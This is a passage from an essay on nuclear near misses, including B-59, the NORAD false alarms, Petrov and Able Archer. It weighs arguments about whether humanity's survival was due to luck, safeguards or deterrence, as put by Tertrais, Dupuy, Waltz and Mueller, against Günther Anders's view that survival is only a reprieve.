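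Other officers from the four submarines doubted Orlov's story. In another version, which the historian Serhii Plokhy follows in *Nuclear Folly* (2021), the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over the boat, firing flares and dazzling the men on the bridge. Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and prepare torpedoes. A signalman got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight, and the delay gave Arkhipov time to notice that the Americans were signalling an apology. If this version is correct, the outcome usually credited to Arkhipov also depended on an accidental delay.

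Participants also disagreed about whether Savitsky had the authority to fire. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that all four submarines could launch a nuclear attack independently of central command, but surviving officers remembered their orders differently. Authority matters less than it may seem, because a captain out of radio contact could not have asked for permission and no electronic lock would have stopped him from firing.

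Even Bruno Tertrais, who thinks writers exaggerate the danger of near misses, allows in his letter to Inference that the world may have come close to nuclear war on this occasion. But he asks why a torpedo fired at an American ship would have led inevitably to "the extinction of all life on earth". The question is reasonable, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war and Kennedy had already declined to retaliate for the downing of the U-2. But the president's military advisers were pressing for an invasion of Cuba, and nobody had a plan for what to do if a nuclear weapon destroyed a ship.

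Luck was not the only reason the world survived October 1962. A Chatham House study of overconfidence in nuclear policy argues that the turning point came when both leaders began to fear that they could no longer control the escalation. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied the safety of American nuclear forces, gives luck a role but does not overstate it, because many other factors shaped the outcome. According to Dupuy's review of Ellsberg, both leaders knew that the survival of humanity was at stake, yet they delayed an agreement for some hours in the hope of better terms, when the estimated chance of a nuclear catastrophe was one in ten. They had the knowledge that Anders grants to everyone, but their haggling suggests that it did not weigh on them in proportion to the danger, at least until they began to fear losing control.

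### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Interceptors took off, followed by the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

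On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed incoming missiles, first two, then more than two hundred. Bomber crews started their engines. This time the cause was a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. The numbers changed erratically, different command posts received different figures, and the sensors again showed nothing.

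Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, writes in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, who reported a launch of 220 Soviet missiles and then rang back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone would soon be dead. A minute before he would have telephoned the president, a third call told him that the other warning systems had detected no launch. Gates connects the story with the false alarm of November 1979, but that one happened in the middle of the morning, so the night alarm of June 1980 fits better. Brzezinski seems to have understood well enough what was about to happen to him, yet he was preparing to recommend retaliation, and he stopped because of a correction from the sensors.

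A few weeks after the first of these alarms, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alerts were not rare. "There is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me," he added. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms in 1980 and reported that the system as a whole had worked, since people had correctly judged the false information the machines produced. Shulman and the senators can both be right, because officers who have rejected many false alarms know their equipment well but may also be slow to worry about the next one.

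### Two scares in 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Relations between Washington and Moscow were already bad. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite warning centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, reported the launch of an American missile and then of four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

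Weiner goes too far in thinking that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting an American attack. Petrov could not launch anything. A report of a real attack would have gone to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the ground radars, which were not showing anything, would have provided a check within minutes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued on these grounds that Petrov's role in preventing a war is more complicated than the legend. Petrov did stop a false warning at the first step, in a tense month and under a frail leadership, and nobody knows how many of the later steps would have stopped it.

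Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false also matter for Anders's diagnosis. Petrov thought that five missiles were too few for a real attack and that the satellites were unreliable. An officer could reach both conclusions without picturing a destroyed city. Petrov may have pictured one, but his explanation does not depend on it, and neither do the Joint Chiefs' reasons for not using atomic bombs in Korea.

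Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. A secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, concluded that the exercise may have put relations "on a hair trigger", and that the officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". This closely fits what Pelopidas means by luck, because the right decision did not come from any procedure.

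The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that there was no war scare. He uses records from the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise. NATO held one every autumn, and the Soviets had good intelligence about it. He finds no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack, and he traces much of the story to a few later accounts. The alert of some air units is compatible with his view, because armies often raise their readiness when an opponent exercises near the border. If he is right, Able Archer was not a near miss, and Perroots would have prevented at most a spiral that had hardly begun.

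### A research rocket in 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. To them, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode at high altitude and blind their radars, which Russian planners expected to happen before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The operators kept tracking the rocket until they saw that it was not heading for Russia.

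Lewis and colleagues include the episode as a case of mistaken identity. Sceptics reply that relations with the West were good, that a single rocket gave Yeltsin little reason to act, and that there is no public evidence of Russian forces preparing to launch. Some also suspect that he exaggerated the drama in public while the war in Chechnya was going badly. A misplaced letter did set off the early steps of a nuclear decision, but they stopped well short of a launch order.

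### Tertrais's reply and his quarrel with Dupuy

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, more cases than anyone who disagrees with him has examined. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge acted prudently, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war and some were very remote from it. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly holds that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

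In *Inference*, Tertrais used this to argue against Dupuy, who had written that a false alarm could set off a global nuclear war. Dupuy's example was the January 2018 alert that warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile. The authorities took thirty-eight minutes to withdraw it, while a president would have five to ten minutes to decide whether to launch American missiles before an attack destroyed them. Tertrais answered that local alarms for civilians have nothing to do with the systems that warn commanders of a nuclear attack. He wrote that the technical, procedural and human barriers in those systems "have functioned properly".

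Tertrais's best evidence is about policy. A false alarm is most dangerous when a country plans to launch as soon as it receives a warning. In July 1980 Carter signed a directive that kept the American policy of not relying on launch on warning, although it left the option open. In 1997 a Clinton administration official went further and explained that the policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. Tertrais concedes that clear public evidence about Russia is lacking. But if these documents describe what a president would have done, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were several decisions away from war, which is how Schelling had wanted such a system to work.

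Dupuy called this "blind optimism" and thought that Tertrais's trust in deterrence, if many people shared it, could lead to a major disaster. He named several scholars and officials at Stanford who were as pessimistic as he was, including Sagan and William Perry, a former secretary of defence. Perry had written that the danger of a nuclear catastrophe was greater than during the Cold War and that most people were "blissfully unaware" of it. Their pessimism does not answer Tertrais, since eminent people can be wrong about false alarms. Dupuy also explained that he had chosen to use Ellsberg's facts for a philosophical inquiry without questioning them. He replied to only two of Tertrais's criticisms, neither about safeguards, so he left Tertrais's case about the individual incidents largely unanswered in this exchange.

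Tertrais is less convincing on what level of risk is acceptable. Commuters, he argues, accept a small chance of dying on the road in return for a daily benefit, so it can be reasonable to accept a small chance of nuclear war for the sake of deterrence. But the risk of dying on the road is known, and a crash leaves nearly everyone else alive. Dupuy's review had described an earlier attempt to set a limit. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Dupuy holds that no probability above zero would justify the gamble. That standard would forbid many things besides nuclear weapons, but Tertrais does not propose another.

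### Counting the barriers

Tertrais often agrees with Lewis and colleagues about what happened but disagrees about what to call it. When a duty officer rejects a false warning, Tertrais counts him as a human barrier that worked, while Lewis and colleagues see a man who made up for a failed system, often against the rules. Weiner objects to treating every such story as proof that deterrence "fails safe", with cooler heads prevailing in the end. Someone who reads every good ending this way could never learn from an incident that the system was unsafe. Calling every good ending a lucky escape is no better, since safeguards come into use only after something has failed, and this reading would put even their successes down to luck.

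A better measure of how close a near miss came is how many safeguards were left. The Chatham House study of overconfidence uses the psychologist James Reason's comparison of a complex system's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. If an error gets through one safeguard and four more lie behind it, the system has shown that it can absorb errors. If the error gets through all but one, and the last holds because of who was on duty that night, avoiding disaster is better described as luck.

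In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute and went through most of its arming steps, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. A safety engineer at an American weapons laboratory who reviewed the accident in 1969 considered that kind of switch inadequate, and a common type of electrical fault could have bypassed it, though a defender of the safeguards can say that the switch was there for this purpose and worked. Weiner writes that the bombs "probably should have detonated", which overstates the case for the second one, because it hit the ground at high speed and broke apart. An explosion would have been a catastrophe for North Carolina and perhaps for much of the East Coast, but, as Schelling's distinction implies, it would not necessarily have led to war.

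The cases of attack warning and crisis look quite different from one another by this measure:

| Incident | What stopped it | What still stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Officers on board, and possibly a delay in the hatch | Little before firing, then the restraint of Kennedy and Khrushchev |
| NORAD alarms, 1979 and 1980 | Direct checks of satellites and radars | Senior commanders, the president, a policy of not relying on warning |
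| Petrov, 1983 | The duty officer's judgement | Ground radars, the general staff, Andropov |
| Able Archer, 1983 | An American decision not to respond | Soviet knowledge that it was an exercise, if Miles is right |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Continued tracking of the rocket | Yeltsin's decision, good relations with the West |

B-59 is the only incident on the list that seems to have come very close to a nuclear explosion. This supports Tertrais's view of most of the incidents, but Pelopidas's view of the most important one.

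Counting the barriers can mislead, though, if they are not independent. The officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 did so partly because nothing in the news suggested an attack. Had the 1979 tape run on 27 October 1962, the duty officers, their commanders and the president would all have been expecting the worst, and each would have been more likely to believe the warning. A crisis can weaken several barriers at once. The calm in November 1979 was an unplanned safeguard that would have been missing when the danger was greatest.

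To tell luck from control, a historian would want to know the person's instructions, whether most others in the post would have acted the same way, and whether the next barrier depended on the same information. For many incidents, those facts are still secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that classified data will keep every list of close calls biased and incomplete, and that the real number is presumably higher than the known one. Lewis and colleagues make the same point about China and North Korea, about which little is public. India's strikes in May 2025 on Pakistani bases with probable nuclear roles may one day belong on the list, but the public record does not show how near either government came to considering nuclear use. Secrecy can also hide successes, such as false alarms that a junior technician dismissed in seconds.

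How strongly a long list of near misses supports the luck explanation depends on how near they were. Dozens of false alarms that officers easily rejected are evidence that the safeguards work, while one or two that only chance stopped are evidence that they don't. Kalanyos would object to weighing luck like this, because he defines it as what escapes the calculation of risk and criticises writers who try to put a number on it. But if nobody can say even roughly how large a part luck played, nobody can say that war was likely without it. The luck explanation can then only cast doubt on the argument from survival, not support Anders's diagnosis.

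### What people learn from a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat a narrow escape as a warning. They asked students and people who worked in the space programme to judge the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager whose mission escaped by chance about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and higher than the one whose mission failed.

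In another experiment, participants operated a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather, given a stated risk of ruining the vehicle. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage were more willing to take the risk than those who did not, although both groups faced the same odds. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that the odds felt less dangerous to the first group. This resembles Anders's gap between knowing and feeling, on a small and measurable scale. However, the participants were risking only a rover, so the experiment is limited evidence of how a president would act in a crisis.

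Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found, mainly by studying responses to hurricanes, that the effect depends on how people interpret the escape. People who see a disaster that did not happen prepare less for the next one, while those reminded how close the damage came see a disaster that almost happened and take more care. Kennedy and Khrushchev seem to have seen the Cuban crisis as a disaster that almost happened, since the hotline and the test ban followed within a year. The complacency that troubled Shulman in 1979 fits the other interpretation. Kalanyos expects officials who have lived through nuclear luck to become less confident and more cautious. That is plausible for those who recognise it as luck, but their successors mainly know that nothing happened.

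Chatham House proposes training to counter this. It wants officials to hold "premortems", in which they imagine that someone has used a nuclear weapon by accident and work backwards to the causes. It also complains that courses on nuclear history dwell on treaties and strategic decisions and often overlook what the weapons do to people. Simulations, it adds, can leave soldiers less sensitive to using the weapons. Anders had called for exercises of the imagination for the same reason, though he wanted them for everyone.

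In 1960 Schelling listed inertia, lack of initiative and "lack of imagination about the reality of war" among the things that kept the balance between the superpowers fairly stable. People who do not vividly expect an attack are less tempted to strike first to forestall one, and they raise fewer false alarms. Anders wrote that adequate fear would keep people in a continual state of alarm. An officer in that state at Serpukhov-15 might have found it harder to believe that five missiles were too few for a real attack.

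## The case that peace needed neither understanding nor luck

Schelling's point about lack of imagination suggests that people who could not picture a nuclear war might still have been unlikely to start one. The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller gave different reasons to believe this. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz argued that fear of retaliation deters even crude and callous rulers from attacking a nuclear state. Mueller replied in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the major powers would have avoided another world war even without the bomb. They cannot both be entirely right, but either explanation would undermine the premise that people blind to the apocalypse would probably have had a nuclear war by now.

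### How little deterrence asks of a leader

Before 1945 a government could go to war expecting to win, and expecting even defeat to be bearable. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that a series of possible but not very likely events would end in a compromise peace. Waltz argues that no such hope is reasonable against a nuclear-armed enemy, and that a leader needs no fine judgement to see this. He thinks that once leaders have to ask "Do we expect to lose one city or two, two cities or ten?", they stop thinking about running risks and start worrying about how to avoid them.

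A leader can also be deterred without being sure that the enemy would retaliate. With conventional weapons, an attack can make sense if success is probable, but with nuclear weapons it makes sense only if success is certain. Waltz applied this to China's small arsenal around 1980. One analyst had pointed out that the missiles were inaccurate, the bombers were obsolete and the Soviet Union had probably located almost all of them. Waltz answered that "almost all" would not comfort a Soviet leader, who would be risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk without being sure of keeping Moscow. McNamara had thought that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill at least a fifth of its people, but Waltz called such estimates absurdly high.

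None of this requires a humane ruler, or even a very rational one. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he quickly stopped goading Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. Waltz, borrowing a phrase, says that such men, like other rulers, are "sensitive to costs" because they want to keep a country to rule.

Anders wrote that inhibitions shrink as deeds grow, while Waltz holds that caution grows with the possible damage. Both can be right, because Anders is talking about harm to other people and Waltz about harm to oneself. Almost anyone can imagine being hit in retaliation, even if the attack that provokes it is too large to imagine. Anders's bomber pilot, who was thinking about his refrigerator, might have felt nothing for the city below him, but a threat to his own home would probably have got his attention.

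Blindness may even make the threat more believable. A government that has just lost its cities gains nothing by destroying someone else's, so an attacker might hope that it would not retaliate. Dupuy concluded that leaders must seem mad to deter anyone. Tertrais replied in Inference that Schelling and most other analysts found this approach unpromising, and that Schelling recommended ambiguity instead. But a leader who vividly pictured the people his missiles would kill might well refuse to fire them in revenge, so the threat is easier to believe from a leader who does not picture them.

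Waltz sometimes claims more than his argument needs. In a passage that Scott Sagan quotes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, their book-length debate, Waltz writes that the catastrophic results of a nuclear exchange are "easy to imagine", so leaders will "shrink in horror" from starting one. He treats this as obvious, though it contradicts Anders. Yet in 1981 he had written that nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like or what happens after the first city is hit, and that this uncertainty itself inhibits first use. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) complained that scholars and policymakers had "yet to grasp" what the weapons implied for strategy. He meant that they worried too much, and he would have counted Anders among them. Still, he believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace for decades even though people misunderstood them.

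### Two leaders under the same threat

Suppose two leaders each want a neighbour's province and could take it with tanks. The neighbour has nuclear weapons and might use them if invaded. One leader pictures the deaths of millions on both sides, while the other counts only his own losses. Both decide not to invade, and an observer who sees only that there was no war cannot tell them apart.

Invading the province is worth the risk to a leader only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of nuclear retaliation, *G* is what the province is worth to him and *L* is what he thinks he would lose in a nuclear war. Suppose *G* is 1 for both leaders, while *L* is 100 for the one who counts only his own losses and 10,000 for the one who pictures the millions. If the chance of retaliation is 20 percent, both have an expected gain of 0.8, but the self-centred leader has an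 expected loss of 20 and the imaginative one a loss of 2,000, so neither has reason to invade. These numbers are invented, but any large risk of retaliation would deter both leaders.

If Waltz is right, societies blind to the danger had almost as good a chance of surviving the nuclear age as those that saw it, so their survival is only weak evidence against the diagnosis of apocalypse blindness.

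The two leaders differ when the risk is small. By the same arithmetic, the self-centred leader will accept any gamble with less than about a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war, while the imaginative one will accept only those below about 1 in 10,000. The risk from a show of force, or from secretly shipping missiles to an ally, might fall between those limits. Waltz would object that leaders do not calculate like this, because the thought of catastrophe makes them careful whatever the odds. He cites Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban crisis. Both were careful once the crisis had begun, but Khrushchev had already sent the missiles, and a leader who felt the possible deaths more strongly might not have done so.

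### Where the threat does not reach

The fear of retaliation can restrain someone who is deciding whether to attack, but it cannot restrain a faulty computer chip. Waltz recognizes this and requires that part of a deterrent force can survive an attack, that the force does not have to fire early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that nobody can set it off by accident or without authority. He expects self-interest to lead states to meet these conditions. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so their owners can wait before responding, and no government wants to suffer retaliation because one of its warheads went astray. Other countries, fearing that a nuclear state might panic, will try not to make it nervous. If somebody did fire, he thinks the shock of a few warheads would soon stop the fighting.

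In the debate with Waltz, Sagan objects that a country's interest in safety does not determine what its soldiers do. Large organisations work by routine and look for trouble where they have found it before, and their members come to care more about narrow goals than about the purpose those goals serve. Sagan tests this first on the United States, whose armed forces are professional and under firm civilian control, and expects any problems there to be worse elsewhere. He compares the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to a walk across thin ice. His officers resemble Anders's conscientious specialists, and if Sagan is right, their leaders' fear of ruin does not guarantee that they will be careful.

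If the peace rests on self-interest, a false alarm is especially dangerous when a leader believes it, because he thinks he is already losing everything that deterrence threatened to take from him. If he counts only his own losses, he has little reason to hold back, except the hope that restraint might save some of his cities. A leader who pictures the dead also has reason to hold back because revenge would kill millions of people and save nobody.

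Rulers with nothing left to lose pose a similar difficulty. Waltz thinks that nuclear weapons would have restrained Hitler in the 1930s, but he finds it easy to believe that Hitler would have fired them in 1945 whatever the consequences for Germany. Waltz replies that a beaten ruler loses his authority. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and no one responded. Waltz adds that no country would press a nuclear state to the point of decisive defeat. The second reply is stronger, because the first makes the outcome depend on whichever subordinate receives the order.

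Waltz was also too confident about smaller wars. *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, quotes him as saying in 2000 that India and Pakistan could "no longer fight even a conventional war over Kashmir". They had fought one at Kargil the year before, and the fighting of May 2025 also grew out of the Kashmir dispute. His theory fits these events better than his forecast does, because he had argued in 1981 that deterrence does not protect disputed territory. Neither side used nuclear weapons on either occasion, as he would have expected.

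### Mueller's peace without a motive for war

Mueller points out that anyone who claims nuclear weapons prevented a third world war has to assume that one would otherwise have happened. He thinks it would not have. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and the only two countries able to start another had both been on the winning side and dominated their own regions afterwards. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Both governments also believed that a small war could easily grow into a large one, and the Korean War probably strengthened that belief.

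Stalin also had reason to be cautious because he knew what American industry could do. During the war the United States had supplied his country with 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots. Mueller argues that even if the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, the Soviet Union would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop the Americans from mobilising for a long war.

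He also sees a trend away from war that began long before the bomb. The Netherlands gave up the struggle for power in 1713 and Sweden in 1721, and after the First World War most Europeans stopped thinking of war as natural or glorious. By his count, the 48 richest countries fought almost no wars with one another between 1945 and 1988. Nuclear weapons can hardly explain why Spain and Italy stayed at peace. In *Pax Americana Is a Myth*, Mueller (2020) still held that aversion to war, rather than American power, explains the decline of international war.

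On this account, survival doesn't show whether leaders could imagine nuclear catastrophe, because even those who couldn't had no reason to start a war. Mueller also argues against crediting luck. His 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter", lists surprise attacks, accidental wars, nuclear terrorism and other disasters that experts feared but that never happened. He concludes that either we are "the luckiest people in history" or the experts overstated the risks.

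Mueller does credit leaders with some imagination, however. In 1988 he thought it highly unlikely that they would be "so unimaginative" as to need the bomb to remind them how horrible a big war could be. A jump from the fiftieth floor is more terrifying than one from the fifth, he wrote, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both. The leaders he describes understood war quite well, but they were remembering a war that most people had survived. The American diplomat Averell Harriman described Stalin as determined never to go through the horrors of another one. Stalin remembered a devastated country that had gone on to rebuild. That memory contained nothing like the end of humanity, so he could dread another world war and still be blind in Anders's sense.

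### The crises Mueller has to explain

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz doubts that memory alone could have kept the peace, because coalitions turned back Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, yet each new expansionist thought he would be cleverer than the last. Mueller answers that the First World War did teach most of Europe its lesson, and that Hitler was almost the only person there willing to risk another. Mueller may be right, but Hitler's willingness was still enough to start a second world war.

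In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Jervis agrees with much of Mueller's argument but thinks it overstates how strongly the prospect of conventional war deters states. Conventional wars can be won quickly and with limited losses, as Germany showed in 1940 and Israel in 1967, and the winner can profit from them. Even the Soviet Union may have felt that the Second World War was worth its terrible losses. By contrast, a nuclear war could ruin both sides within days or hours, before anyone had time to negotiate. Jervis adds that contented states have also gone to war, because what one state does for its own security can threaten another.

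If nobody wanted war, it is also odd that leaders ran such risks over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. According to *The Nuclear Seduction*, leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries admitted that they had many times known their actions could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Mueller replies that these confrontations all ended on "rather low rungs on the escalatory ladder". In his account, Korea was a limited probe that got out of hand, and in the Cuban crisis of 1962 Khrushchev was looking for a way out from the start and Kennedy was ready to accept embarrassing terms. Mueller quotes David Welch and James Blight, who put the odds that the Americans would have gone to war at "next to zero".

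This is a good answer about what the two leaders wanted, but it does not cover events outside their control. Jervis quotes Kennedy as saying, when he heard that an American U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." The captain of B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, so Khrushchev's wish for a way out could not restrain him. Contentment can also end, and Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, is no longer the satisfied power that Mueller described in 1988.

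### Whether seeing one's own ruin is enough

A deterrence theorist could reply to Anders that the missing imagination does not matter, because a leader who sees that an attack would destroy his own country understands nuclear war well enough to avoid it. Waltz quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote near the start of the nuclear age that "the prediction is more important than the fact". He also cites Patrick Morgan's view that anyone who tries to calculate the damage a nuclear war would do has missed the point. Jervis did not expect a nuclear war to exterminate human life. If he was right, a leader who sees only his own country's ruin overlooks less than Anders thought.

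That is a reasonable answer for one decision, whether to attack a country that can strike back. In Vietnam, where American officials had little fear of nuclear retaliation, something else had to restrain them, such as the nuclear taboo. Fear for oneself is also a poor guide to small risks and false alarms. Waltz notes that fallout from an all-out war between the superpowers would kill millions of people outside their borders, but a leader who counts only his own losses would ignore those deaths.

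Anders also asked for more than restraint. He wanted people to be able to take responsibility for what they were prepared to do. A leader who holds back only because he fears for his own capital city is still prepared to destroy another country's.

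## Why Anders held that survival is only a reprieve

Anders thought that restraint, whatever its cause, could never end the danger. In February 1959 he taught a two-day seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age at the Free University of Berlin, and at the students' request he gave them a list of theses to discuss. A Mexican journal reprinted the list as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019). He wrote that a new age began on the day of Hiroshima, because from then on people could turn any place on earth, or the whole earth, into another Hiroshima. He called it the last age, even if it lasted for ever, because only extinction can end the possibility of self-extinction.

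Anders called this age the time of the end, as distinct from the end of time, the extinction that may or may not follow. In the time of the end, he thought, the basic moral question is no longer how we should live but whether we will. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) quotes an English version of his view that our duty is to "make The End Time endless". Anders's German word for this idea was *Frist*, a reprieve, and Dupuy compares it to a stay of execution in *Nuclear Peace as the Mock Version of the Gospel*, published in Church Life Journal.

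The two phrases became the title of a 1972 collection, *Endzeit und Zeitenende*, which has appeared since 1981 as *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat"). In *Endzeit-Stimmungsbild*, Dries and Walker (2023) think the 1972 edition came out too late, because the antinuclear movement Anders had helped shape had already died down.

### Knowledge that nobody can destroy

Anders had given his reason for calling survival a reprieve in 1957, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*. Even if governments stopped testing and making bombs and then destroyed every one they had, he argued, people would still "have" the bomb because they would know how to make it. In an age of mass production, the design matters more than any single object, and he called the blueprints "indestructible like Plato's ideas". Complete disarmament would therefore be "hardly more than a respite or a postponement". He concluded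 that people can avert the danger only by "daily repeated acts". They have to resolve never to use the bomb, although they will always be able to.

Anders was right that nobody can unlearn the physics, but he gave too little weight to the difference between knowing how to build a bomb and having one. Dupuy thinks states could rebuild their weapons within a few months of abolishing them. Even so, those months would leave time for second thoughts, inspections and negotiation, whereas a president warned of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide.

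A danger that never disappears need not end in disaster. If the risk of nuclear war beginning in any given year stayed at 1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. If people instead halved that annual risk every ten years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war forever would be about 82 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a reprieve can in principle be endless, as Anders hoped, if the risk keeps falling fast enough.

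### Deterrence as extortion

In 1957 Anders warned his readers against "cunning seducers" who claimed that states make the bomb only as a deterrent, in order not to use it. He replied that nothing had ever existed whose only use was to go unused. At best, there were things that people sometimes left unused because the threat of using them was enough. Besides, the United States had already used the bomb on two cities.

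The first part of this reply looks weaker now than it did then, because Washington and Moscow built tens of thousands of warheads, kept them for years and dismantled them without firing one at an enemy.

Anders's later argument against deterrence does not depend on what happens to the warheads. In the theses he attacked a view he found in both the philosopher Karl Jaspers and the Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss, that only the threat of total annihilation could hold totalitarianism in check. Anders replied that the Americans were in no danger of falling under totalitarian rule when they dropped the bomb, and that this view dated from the years of their nuclear monopoly and had since become suicidal. He also argued that totalitarian governments change, whereas an atomic war would rule out any further change. He thought the threat was itself totalitarian, because it turned the earth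 into one concentration camp with no way out.

Anders was right that such governments change, since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. But a defender of deterrence can answer that the threat kept the peace until then.

Anders went on to call the bomb an uninterrupted act of extortion, simply because it exists. On this view, nuclear states have been using their weapons continuously since Nagasaki. This fairly describes what a nuclear threat does to the people under it, but it changes the meaning of "use". A robber who points a gun at someone has used it, and whether he fires still matters a great deal to his victim. Decades of threats do not show that anyone was likely to explode a bomb.

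### Whether he predicted a war

Anders gave neither a date nor a percentage in these texts. In his essay for Dissent (1956), he described people as "granted survival only until further orders", which allows for a wait of any length. The following year he gave a conditional warning rather than a forecast, writing that we are lost if we fail to persuade mankind never to take the step.

In the theses, Anders went further and wrote about the coming atomic war in the future tense. He expected it to involve less hatred than any earlier war because attackers and victims would not see one another. In the closing lines he urged readers to keep the disaster stubbornly in mind. Costello's English quotation has "the strong possibility of the disaster", but the Spanish edition has *intensa probabilidad*, an intense probability, and then mentions people paralysed by the gloomy probability of catastrophe.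 The difference matters because each decade without nuclear war makes a high probability harder to defend, but is compatible with a possibility.

In 1986, about a month after the Chernobyl reactor accident, Anders addressed an international congress of doctors who opposed nuclear war. In his message, published in English as *Ten theses on Chernobyl* (Anders, 2014), he said the first stage of what he had warned against had "perhaps commenced". He now held that nuclear power stations threatened all life on earth, and that building and running them was worse than the military use of atomic energy. He was wrong about this. Chernobyl killed people and emptied towns, but no reactor accident has come close to ending life on earth.

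Some of this exaggeration was probably deliberate. In 1982, Anders asked readers to see him as an advocate of militant theses that "at least deserve to be attacked" (Dawsey, *History after Hiroshima*, 2004).

On the best reading, Anders was sure that nuclear disaster would always be possible and believed it was likely unless people changed. Eighty-one years without nuclear war count against the likelihood, unless people did change, but they cannot count against the possibility.

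### Noah and the self-defeating prophecy

Anders wrote in the hope that decades without nuclear war would prove him wrong. "I have published these words in order to keep them from becoming true," he wrote at the end of the theses, in the English text that Costello quotes. According to the Spanish edition, he added that nothing is more terrible than being right.

Anders put the same thought into a fable in the first chapter of *Endzeit und Zeitenende*. Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, quotes it from a French book on Anders by the philosopher Thierry Simonelli, who follows the German closely. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man mourning his child or his wife may do, and walks into the city. A curious crowd asks him who has died. He answers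 that many people have died, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. Asked when this happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He explains that nobody will be left to mourn after the flood, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". Later a roofer joins them, because it is already raining over the mountains.

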